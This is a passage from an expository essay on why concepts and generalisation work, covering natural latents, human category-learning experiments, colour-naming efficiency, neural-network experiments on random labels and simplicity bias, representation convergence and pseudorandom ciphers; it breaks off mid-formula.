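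A more basic objection is that almost nothing people have words for survives forever. A sealed box that once held a dog will eventually retain only conserved quantities, such as its energy. Taken literally, then, the infinite limit explains the concept of energy but not the concept of a dog. The 2023 review concludes that interesting abstractions exist at a finite stage, and suggests looking for plateaus, where the remaining information stays roughly level for a long time before falling again.

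Suppose a system has one slow bit, which flips with a probability of one in a million at each step, and a million fast bits that become random at every step. After one step, the fast bits carry no information about the past. The slow bit still carries 0.99 bits about its original value after 1,000 steps, and practically none after 10 million. Between those extremes, the slow bit is the right summary of the system. Simon's building has a similar intermediate period, because temperature differences between rooms last long after those within a room have disappeared. Likewise, a dog stays a dog far longer than the molecules in its fur stay in the same arrangement.

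It is unclear how well this works for more complicated systems. According to the review, Wentworth and a colleague failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Wentworth reported more success with a neural network that generates images, but had not published either experiment.

### When one mind can translate another's concepts

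A shared environment might still leave two minds with different concepts. Quine, the American philosopher, popularised the problem that two theories can make identical predictions while describing different things behind the observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when translation is nevertheless possible. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable, or latent, which need not be the same for both. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

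- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given the latent.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

Yudkowsky's two parity-linked systems have a natural latent, which is whether their states are odd-numbered or even-numbered. We can learn this from either system, and once we know it, learning the exact state of one doesn't help us predict the other. Alice uses this latent, but Bob might not think about odd and even numbers at all. He could use the exact state of one system instead, since that also accounts for the whole connection. Alice's concept can still be translated into Bob's terms, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out whether its number is odd or even.

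Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation will determine it. They also prove that only natural latents guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be translatable in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

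The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias was initially equally likely, someone who knows the second batch is uncertain about the first batch's majority by only 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

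In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent, because it can be estimated from any sizeable chunk and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. But many systems have no natural latent. If two coins agree 90 per cent of the time, knowing how one landed doesn't establish anything about the other for certain, so no variable can satisfy both conditions exactly. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts always share some feature and are independent once that feature is known.

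Everyday concepts fit the definition less neatly than temperature does. If each half of a handwritten 6 reveals the digit, "6" satisfies redundancy. But according to the 2023 review, part of the digit can also reveal the writer's style, which is a clue to the rest. The digit alone therefore does not make the halves independent, and a natural latent would have to include the style as well. By the same reasoning, the front of a dog is evidence about the back even after we know it is a dog, because both have the same coat, so "dog" would be only part of a natural latent.

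The theorem guarantees that Bob could work out Alice's concept, but not that he has a separate concept of his own for it. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to converge on natural latents because they are efficient and robust. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts, so using it saves effort. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals, so it is robust if some observations are missing. They present this argument as an intuition. They also assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, which replaces the problem of measuring similarity with that of choosing the parts.

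Another question is whether these latents can be calculated from data. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which claimed that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, some function of the observations is also one. A step in the proof was invalid. In August 2026, Lorell posted a new proof, developed with language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It shows that the function's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original latent. For a latent with a total error of 0.001 bits, this guarantees only that the function's error is below 1.8 bits, a bound too weak to be much use. Readers soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

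### What people find easy to learn

The theorems concern which concepts would be useful, while experiments can show which ones people prefer. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested people on eight objects that varied in three attributes, such as colour, shape and size. The experimenters divided the objects into two groups of four. Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its group and then learned the right answer. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types if we ignore which attribute plays which role. The table gives an example of each type and the fewest mentions of attributes, counting repeats, needed to define it using only "and", "or" and "not".

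| Type | Example of a group | Groups of this type | Mentions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 6 | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 6 | 4 |
| III | Large black objects and small squares | 24 | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: black, square, large | 8 | 5 |
| V | White objects, except that among large squares it is the black one | 24 | 6 |
| VI | Objects with one or three of: black, square, large | 2 | 10 |

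Participants found type I easiest, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equally difficult, and type VI was the hardest. Each type puts half the objects in each group, so the labels always have the same entropy. A learner that treated all 70 groups as equally likely would find all the types equally hard, so the differences must come from the participants' inductive bias.

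Jacob Feldman extended the experiment in 2000 to 41 types of concept with three or four attributes. He showed people all the objects, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then asked them to classify each object from memory. People did worse as the concept's shortest formula got longer. For the six original types, Feldman gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty exactly.

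However, Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that Feldman's method did not always find the shortest formula. The table gives the corrected lengths, which make type III as simple as type II, although people found type II easier. Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found that type II was not reliably easier than type IV, and that its advantage depended on factors such as whether the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule. The measure also depends on which operations are treated as basic. If "one or the other but not both" is a basic operation, a formula for type VI needs only three mentions. The experiments are good evidence that people prefer some kind of simplicity, but they do not establish which description language the mind uses.

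Because the experimenters invented these groups, the results don't show whether the preference suits the world outside the laboratory. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues studied everyday categories in 1976. They asked 200 people to list attributes of things at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, with 90 seconds for each. People listed few attributes that all furniture shares, many more for chairs, and only a few extra for kitchen chairs. The researchers called the middle level basic, and found that it is the most general level at which members have similar shapes and people use similar movements for all of them. People usually named pictures at this level and recognised them fastest at it.

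These results fit Yudkowsky's account, because "chair" covers about as many things as it can while still allowing many predictions about each. In *Entropy, and Short Codes*, he adds that basic-level words tend to be short because people use them often; "chair", for example, has fewer syllables than "recliner" or "furniture".

However, a list of attributes reflects what people know about things as well as what the things have in common. Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and robin to be basic categories, because anthropologists had found that traditional societies name plants and animals at about that level, but for their participants the basic categories were tree, fish and bird. In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found that dog and bird experts identified particular kinds in their own field as quickly as they identified something as a dog or a bird. The same animals fall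 into clusters at several levels, and people's experience affects which level they use most easily.

### Words for colours

Colours are a harder test, because the spectrum has no gaps between red, yellow and green, and languages divide it differently. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies named 330 coloured chips. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby used these data and English data to test whether colour words are an efficient code.

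In their model, a speaker has a slightly imprecise idea of a colour and chooses a word for it, and a listener reconstructs the colour from the word. The vocabulary's complexity is the mutual information between the speaker's idea and the word, and its accuracy is the mutual information between the word and the colour. A more complex vocabulary can be more accurate. Two words can convey at most 1 bit, and the 11 basic colour terms of English at most about 3.5. The researchers calculated the highest possible accuracy for each level of complexity and found that the languages came close to it. Most also did better than artificial versions made by shifting their boundaries around the colour wheel.

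This suggests that languages group colours efficiently, but the model's measure of similarity comes from human vision, so the result could mean that colour words fit our perception more than they fit the world. The calculation also depends on how often people need to mention each colour. Nobody has direct records of this for so many languages, so the calculation uses estimates based partly on the naming data themselves.

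Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that what people need to talk about shapes their colour words. They found that languages distinguish warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and that objects in 20,000 photographs tended to have warmer colours than their backgrounds. Zaslavsky and colleagues replied in 2019 that the structure of colour vision could explain the difference in precision, but their own analysis also found signs of communicative need that vision could not explain. Colin Twomey and colleagues (2021) estimated communicative needs separately for 130 languages and found that the needs varied considerably. The efficiency result has held up so far, but a vocabulary that is efficient for one community need not be efficient for another.

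### Concepts that serve a purpose

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essays raised the same issue with simpler examples. One imagined collecting vanadium but being able to carry only small rocks, and invented the word "Sparg" for a small rock containing vanadium. Size and vanadium content are unrelated, so Spargs are not a cluster. Another suggested that someone who likes red flowers has good reason to want a word for them, even though flowers come in many colours and many other things are red.

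If one rock in ten is small, one in ten contains vanadium, and the two properties are independent, then one rock in a hundred is a Sparg. An efficient code for rocks in general would use 3.3 bits for each property and 6.6 bits for a Sparg, so a special word would save nothing. But the collector needs rocks with both properties. As a reply to the comment observed, the two therefore occur together unusually often among the rocks the collector brings home, so anyone who watches will find the word useful for prediction.

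A concept can also be valuable because it helps prevent harmful mistakes. One commenter noted that the best language would not simply minimise average message length, because some rare messages, such as warnings about tigers, are urgent.

The philosopher John Dupré made a more systematic case that the world has no single correct division into kinds, most fully in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). He calls his position promiscuous realism. It is realist because the similarities between things are real, and promiscuous because there are many of them and different purposes make different ones important. For example, botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but gardeners and cooks don't call them lilies. Carpenters use the name cedar for timber from more than one botanical family, because they care about the wood's scent and resistance to rot rather than the tree's ancestry.

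Dupré's examples are consistent with the idea that concepts follow clusters. Carpenters can predict how a piece of cedar will behave, and botanists can predict which genes two related trees share, so both classifications pick out real regularities. But the examples count against the stronger claim that the world determines a single set of concepts for all minds. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is compatible with this, because a natural latent is always relative to two chosen parts of the world. A carpenter who compares two planks and a botanist who compares two genomes may find different latents. The examples are a bigger problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that very different minds will mostly use the same concepts. Minds with different needs may attend to different parts of the world, even if each could learn the other's concepts.

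### Quine's evolutionary answer

Whether a concept follows a cluster or a purpose, the learner must already have some sense of similarity. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine argued that part of this sense must be innate. A child who learns the word "yellow" from a few examples has to treat some new things as more like those examples than others, and can't have learned to do this from words. He then asked why our innate sense of similarity should match the groupings in nature well enough for our predictions to come true. He attributed the match to natural selection. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing, so the survivors passed on a better one.

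This offers a way out of Yudkowsky's circle. A learner can start looking for clusters with a rough measure of similarity, supplied by its ancestors' successes and failures, and then improve it. This also explains why the measure reflects needs as well as clusters, since selection favours distinctions that affect survival, whether or not they matter for anything else.

Quine himself pointed out that colour, which is prominent in our innate sense of similarity and useful for finding food, plays little part in basic physics. Scientists therefore have to replace innate similarity with standards from their theories. A marsupial mouse looks much more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo because the two have a more recent common ancestor. Selection can explain why people notice that the two mice look alike, but it can't directly explain why people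 were able to discover that the resemblance was misleading, because our ancestors' survival never depended on classifying marsupials correctly.

Selection also cannot distinguish between concepts that agree about everything that has happened so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone first examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If that date is still in the future, an ancestor who sorted leaves by grue would have made the same choices as one who sorted them by green, and left the same number of descendants. Our preference for green must therefore depend on something besides its past usefulness, such as green being simpler for the kind of brain that evolution built.

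## Do neural networks succeed because of the world's structure or their own bias?

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than people, because nobody can rerun evolution to see how people would fare with a different sense of similarity. Researchers can change a network's bias without changing its data, or remove the structure from the data without changing the network. Either change can ruin the network's predictions, which suggests that networks succeed because their bias matches the structure in their data. It is harder to establish where that structure comes from, because people chose most of the data and wrote much of it.

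### Removing the structure

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table shows the results for their Inception networks, trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

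| Photographs | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones. Randomising the labels simulates a world with no pattern linking photographs to labels, so no method could have beaten chance on the test photographs. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set by learning the remaining pattern and memorising the exceptions. Their test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

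*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes how this is possible in simpler models that mathematicians can analyse fully. The learned function is the sum of a smooth part that makes good predictions and a spiky part that fits the noise at the training examples but hardly affects predictions elsewhere.

Before these experiments, the standard explanation of generalisation was limited capacity. A learner that can represent few functions can't fit random labels, so if it fits its training data, it has probably found a real pattern. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, √(ln |F| / (2n)), relies on limited capacity because it weakens as the number of functions, |F|, grows. But the CIFAR-10 network has about 1.65 million parameters. If each takes 32 bits and there are 50,000 training examples, the formula only guarantees an error rate within 19 of the best possible, which is uninformative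 because error rates can't exceed 1.

The same training procedure also fitted random labels. This counts against a possible defence of the capacity explanation, that a network's effective capacity is much lower because training reaches only a small fraction of the functions it can represent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had.

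If we explain test accuracy only by the network and its training procedure, we must predict the same accuracy for true and random labels. The accuracies were 86 per cent with true labels and 10 per cent with random ones, so a correct explanation has to include how the photographs relate to their labels.

Randomising the labels removes the relation between photographs and labels but leaves the structure of the photographs intact. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on photographs with random labels and then trained further on new photographs. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new task because the networks had learned properties of the photographs themselves, and sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

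In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues also rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random order, and the networks could still fit the training set. This scrambling destroys no information, since anyone who knew the order could reverse it. A fully connected network feeds every pixel into every neuron of its first layer, and nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbours, so it should learn the scrambled photographs as easily as the originals. A convolutional network relies on patterns in small patches of neighbouring pixels, which the scrambling breaks up.

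### Changing the network

The same experiments show that a network's bias matters even when the data don't change. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 1.74 million parameters, slightly more than the convolutional Inception network has. Both networks fitted all the CIFAR-10 training photographs, but the fully connected network classified 52 per cent of the test photographs correctly, while Inception classified 86 per cent correctly. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. This suits photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. These two properties are the locality and symmetry that Lin and colleagues found in physics.

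The usual techniques for discouraging memorisation made less difference. On CIFAR-10, two of them together raised the Inception network's accuracy from 86 to 89 per cent. On ImageNet, the most effective technique was training on altered copies of the photographs, for example with different cropping or brightness, which raised accuracy from 60 to 73 per cent. The altered copies give the network knowledge about the world, namely that such changes don't affect what a photograph is of.

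A network's built-in bias matters less when there is more training data. Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with a Vision Transformer, which is larger and has fewer built-in assumptions about images. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet was right 94 per cent of the time and the Vision Transformer 72 per cent. On ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training photographs, the Vision Transformer led by 81 per cent to 70. With enough photographs, a flexible network can learn much of what is built into a convolutional network.

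Two architectures differ in many ways, so these comparisons do not isolate a preference for simplicity. The experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Chris Mingard and colleagues, come closer because they change only the spread of a network's random starting weights. A small spread puts the network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs produce similar outputs, while a large spread puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

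The task was to learn functions that map seven bits to one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and nearly all of them are complicated. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a network could give every simple function a higher probability than any complicated one and still nearly always produce a complicated function. If a function's probability halves with each extra bit, this offsets the growth in their number, and the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complicated one.

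Ordered networks come close to this balance. An earlier version of the paper reports that chaotic networks also favour simple functions, but too weakly to offset the greater number of complicated ones. When Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on part of a simple function, the ordered networks predicted the rest well and the chaotic ones did much worse. On complicated functions, neither did much better than chance. Because both kinds were trained on the same data, this is direct evidence for step 4 of the argument, that success depends on a match between bias and data. However, the experiment used functions of seven bits, which are far simpler than photographs.

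Mingard and colleagues also predicted which functions the trained networks would learn. They combined each function's probability before training with how well it fitted the examples. Their predictions were accurate, which suggests that in this setting the simplicity bias comes mainly from the architecture and starting weights, and less from the training algorithm.

### What a preference for simplicity leaves unexplained

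*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that explanations of this type have a gap. The guarantees for small sets of candidate functions hold whether or not the world is simple, but no comparable theorem links the simplicity of one learned function to its accuracy on new cases. A preference for simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple in the same description language.

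In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the simpler of two solutions, by one natural measure, made more errors. The measure is the overall size of a model's adjustable weights. Some learning methods have so many weights that many settings fit the data perfectly, and standard training can select the setting with the smallest overall size. On a collection of handwritten digits, that solution had a size of 220 and an error rate of 1.2 per cent. When the researchers first processed the images with a filter that picks out edges and textures, the size rose to 390 but the error rate halved.

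*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also cites work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tables of data. It therefore matters whether different fields have the same kind of order.

### Compressing photographs, flight delays and number sequences

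Goldblum and colleagues first checked that ordinary datasets have some order. They used a standard program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the size of the program needed to decompress it. After they shuffled the data at random, the smallest size they could reach was 837 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.7 gigabytes after.

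Goldblum and colleagues then compressed the labels of real datasets with trained networks, using the coding method from their proof about random labels. A plain list of labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs takes about 166,000 bits. The compressed version has to include a description of the network, so they kept that description short by letting the parameters vary in only a few thousand random directions and then rounding them. The program for running the network took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. Even with the network and program included, the compressed labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried took much less space than a plain list.

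In another experiment, they gave convolutional networks tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row of a table into an image, with one pixel for each entry. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special connection, so the networks' assumptions about photographs were of no use. The networks still predicted well. If a classifier's compressed description takes K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases is at most

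training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For a 10,000-bit classifier and 100,000 examples, the second term is about 19 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Limits of this kind accounted for most of the networks' performance on the tables. The formula is valid in any world, but it is informative only if a short classifier fits the data. The networks found such classifiers, which is evidence that flight delays and photographs are both fairly simple in a language that suits convolutional networks.

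A neural network that beats chance on a table of data is weak evidence that one bias is best for everything, because a more suitable method may still outperform it. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that methods based on decision trees outperformed deep networks on typical tables of around 10,000 examples.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it, built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 were more strongly biased toward simple sequences.

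GPT-3's preference for simple sequences could have come from its training text, where such sequences are common. To test whether the preference exists before training, the researchers generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols from untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Low-complexity sequences were exponentially more likely than high-complexity ones.

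For sequences of 100 symbols, average complexity was 98.4 for coin flips, 98.0 for untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for trained models, with the largest model lowest. Untrained models could still have a strong preference for the very simplest sequences, because their small difference from coin flips is about what one would see if one output in 270 repeated a single symbol throughout, which coin flips would essentially never do. But most of the trained models' preference for repetition came from the text they learned from.

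### Networks that find hidden parts

Besides a preference for short descriptions, another possible match between networks and the world is a preference for dividing things into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this with five hidden processes that run side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produce one of three symbols and the other two each produce one of four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. They numbered the combinations arbitrarily and added a marker for the start of a sequence, for a vocabulary of 433 tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next token. Nothing in the data indicated that a token such as 347 stood for five separate symbols.

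To predict well, the network must track what the sequence so far implies about the five hidden processes. Each process has a hidden state with three components. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the network's information about one process varies in two dimensions. Tracking all five jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses no information.

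Before training, the network's activity was spread over about 100 dimensions. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of its variation. The joint version would have needed 135 to account for the same share. Shai and colleagues found similar results in networks with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint version. The networks also stored information about different processes in nearly perpendicular directions, so changes in one hardly affected the others.

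The researchers then made the processes depend on each other. In one version, each process in a chain responded to the symbols of those before it. Tracking the processes separately still loses no information, because they are conditionally independent given the symbols. The networks again separated them.

In a harder version, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that is implausible given what is known about the first process is probably noise, so it should also count for less as evidence about the second process. A network that tracks the processes separately misses this connection and predicts less well. Even so, at every level of noise, the networks settled at about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and made better predictions.

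Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards dividing the world into parts, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. But this may be a side effect of training rather than a specific preference for parts. Training gradually adjusts a network in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest, and learning about each process separately may bring the largest early improvement. In either case, such a network will do best at first in a world whose parts are nearly independent, like Simon's building with insulated rooms.

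*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to processes that continually respond to each other, which it calls agents. In one arrangement, each agent passes its output to the next, as in the game of telephone. Tracking N agents jointly takes 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions versus 40. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the networks' activity was within one of the number expected if the networks tracked each agent separately.

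Ehrlich and colleagues also checked that the networks used this information. In a system of two agents, they replaced the part of the network's activity that represented one agent with activity from a different sequence. The network's predictions changed almost exactly as they should if that agent had had a different history.

The division depended on what the networks could observe. When the researchers removed one agent's outputs from the data, the ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the networks' average rose from 16 to 27. Lin and colleagues' warning that discarding variables can make a simple system look complicated therefore applies to networks too. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents, so finding a division is not evidence of a special kind of world. The division saves effort only if the agents are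 simple. It remains unknown whether large language models divide ordinary text in this way.

### Do different models converge on the same structure?

If the world's structure determines what networks learn, networks with different architectures and data should learn similar things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of one world, and the hypothesis is that better models increasingly recover that world from both.

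Huh and colleagues tested this with about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item, the researchers found the ten most similar items according to each model and counted how many appeared in both sets of ten. For two unrelated models, the overlap would be about 1 per cent. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, up to about 16 per cent. They leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

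They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Suppose every event in the world produces one picture and one sentence, and neither leaves anything out. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. Some training methods teach a network to rate the similarity of a and b by

log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))],

whose average over all pairs is the mutual information. The probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so the similarities are too. In reality, a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the argument supports only partial convergence.

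Two studies from 2025 found further evidence that different models learn similar representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's internal representations into another's without any matched examples, which is possible only if the two sets of representations have a similar overall shape. Both models in each pair had learned largely from human writing, so the similarity may come from habits of human language. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models represented small molecules in similar ways, even when one received a string of letters and another the positions of atoms, and this similarity is harder to attribute to human language.

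Two studies from 2026 criticise how researchers measure similarity between networks. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly paired items. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

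In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues also question how far vision and language models agree about which items are neighbours. They found that agreement fell considerably in larger collections, and that what remained was mostly about broad categories. In a collection of a thousand varied pictures, the closest matches for a photograph of a dog may be other pictures of animals. Among millions, they will be dogs of the same breed in similar poses, so agreement requires much finer distinctions.

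There is therefore better evidence that models converge on coarse groupings than on a single detailed picture of the world. Similarly, in Dupré's examples, people can agree that something is a tree and still classify timber differently. Even the coarse agreement between models may have causes other than the world's structure. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favour similar designs and hardware, and that people may steer models towards human ways of thinking.

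### Did people choose learnable problems?

A network's success may also reflect which problems people give it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers the possibility that the way people classify things, collect examples and organise the results helps create simple patterns in datasets, even if nobody puts them in by hand.

The people who labelled CIFAR-10, for example, were asked to keep only photographs with one prominent object that was easy to identify. The dataset also leaves out pickup trucks so that the classes "automobile" and "truck" do not overlap. Before any network was trained, these choices had removed many of the cases that would have been hardest to classify.

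In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured how much this kind of choice matters. They collected new test photographs for ImageNet and asked people whether each one matched its label. For one test set, they tried to choose photographs that people said matched about as often as the original ones, and existing networks scored about 12 percentage points lower than on the original test. For another, they chose the photographs that people most often said matched, and the networks scored about 2 points higher than on the original. The networks, classes and source of the photographs were the same for both sets, so the choice of photographs alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

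Selection of this sort can't be the whole explanation, because it would not work in a patternless world. If each label is set by a coin flip, a given network has about a one in seven billion chance of getting at least 600 out of 1,000 right. Someone who searched through enough random datasets could find one on which the network seemed to succeed, but it would get only about half of the next thousand examples from the same source right. Networks trained on photographs keep working on new photographs, so the people who chose the task must have found a real pattern.

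When a person labels a photograph "cat", the network learns to predict a human judgement, and a simple pattern in those judgements could reflect how brains work more than how animals differ. One way to check is to use tasks whose answers don't depend on human judgement, such as predicting how late a flight will land. Google DeepMind's network GraphCast learned to predict later states of the atmosphere, as estimated from observations and a physical model. In 2023, Rémi Lam and colleagues at the company reported that it beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures of weather forecasting accuracy.

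People chose to forecast the weather partly because decades of earlier work had shown that it was possible. They have had much less success predicting the dates of earthquakes. To estimate fairly how much of the world is learnable, we would need a sample of questions chosen without regard to whether anyone could answer them, and there is no agreed way to draw one. The successes of neural networks are therefore good evidence that many parts of the world have usable structure, but poor evidence of how much of the world does.

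### The order of human minds

Selection works differently for text, though developers choose more of the data than *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* suggests. The paper claims that people hardly construct the data for language models, because the models take in whatever counts as language on the internet. But GPT-2, for example, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated highly. A more important difference between text and a photograph or a weather record is that a person has already processed everything in a text.

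A sentence about taking an umbrella because of dark clouds contains several kinds of order. Clouds precede rain because of physics, people carry umbrellas because they dislike getting wet, and the words come in a certain sequence because of English grammar. A model that predicts the sentence well may be relying on any of these. Writers also leave out most of what they see and mention what they find important, which removes much of the irrelevant detail. Text often includes intermediate steps of reasoning as well, as Danhofer and colleagues point out.

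One way to separate these kinds of order is to change a text's form but keep its content. Julie Kallini and colleagues did this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They rewrote English text by artificial rules, such as shuffling each sentence's words into an order that depended only on the sentence's length. Like the fixed rearrangement of pixels, this shuffle is reversible, so the text still describes the same world. GPT-2 models learned the shuffled text less efficiently than ordinary English, though they did better when the rule moved words only a short distance than when it scattered them across the sentence.

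The models evidently depend on related words being close together. This closeness is a property of language more than of physics, and it probably comes from the limits of human memory. In 2015, Richard Futrell and colleagues found that in all 37 languages they studied, words that depend on each other are closer together than chance would predict. This makes sentences easier for people to produce and understand. Speakers have thus arranged language to suit a learner with limited resources, and a language model benefits from this whatever the text is about.

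## Can a world be simple to describe and still be impossible to learn?

A learner with limited resources benefits when its data suit those limits, as language seems to, but it can also fail completely in a perfectly orderly world. The essay *Why does generalization work* describes a hypothetical universe that follows definite laws but looks random. Good ciphers behave like small universes of this kind. A short program determines all their output, but nobody without the key can predict what comes next from the output so far.

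### A terabyte from 256 bits

Suppose someone tosses a coin 256 times to choose a secret key. A program then encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with that key and saves the results until they fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that JAX, a machine learning library, generates its random numbers the same way.

This terabyte is extremely orderly by the measures that apply to ideal observers. The program and key together take up a few kilobytes at most, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is less than a hundred-millionth of its length. Its Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because only the key is random. The first 64 bytes are almost certainly enough to identify the key, since a wrong key has about a 1 in 2⁵¹² chance of reproducing those 512 bits and there are only 2²⁵⁶ keys. An observer with unlimited computing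 power could therefore try every key, find the right one and predict the rest of the file without error.

No real observer could do this. There are about 10⁷⁷ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. Nobody knows a much faster method for a good cipher. Prediction therefore fails, even though the file meets both of the conditions that seemed sufficient earlier. The part an observer has seen carries information about the part it has not seen, and the connection between them has a short description.

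Cryptographers define this property through tests. A pseudorandom generator G turns a random seed s of k bits into a longer string of n bits. A test D is any algorithm that reads a string and answers 0 or 1. The generator is secure if, for every test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of k, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

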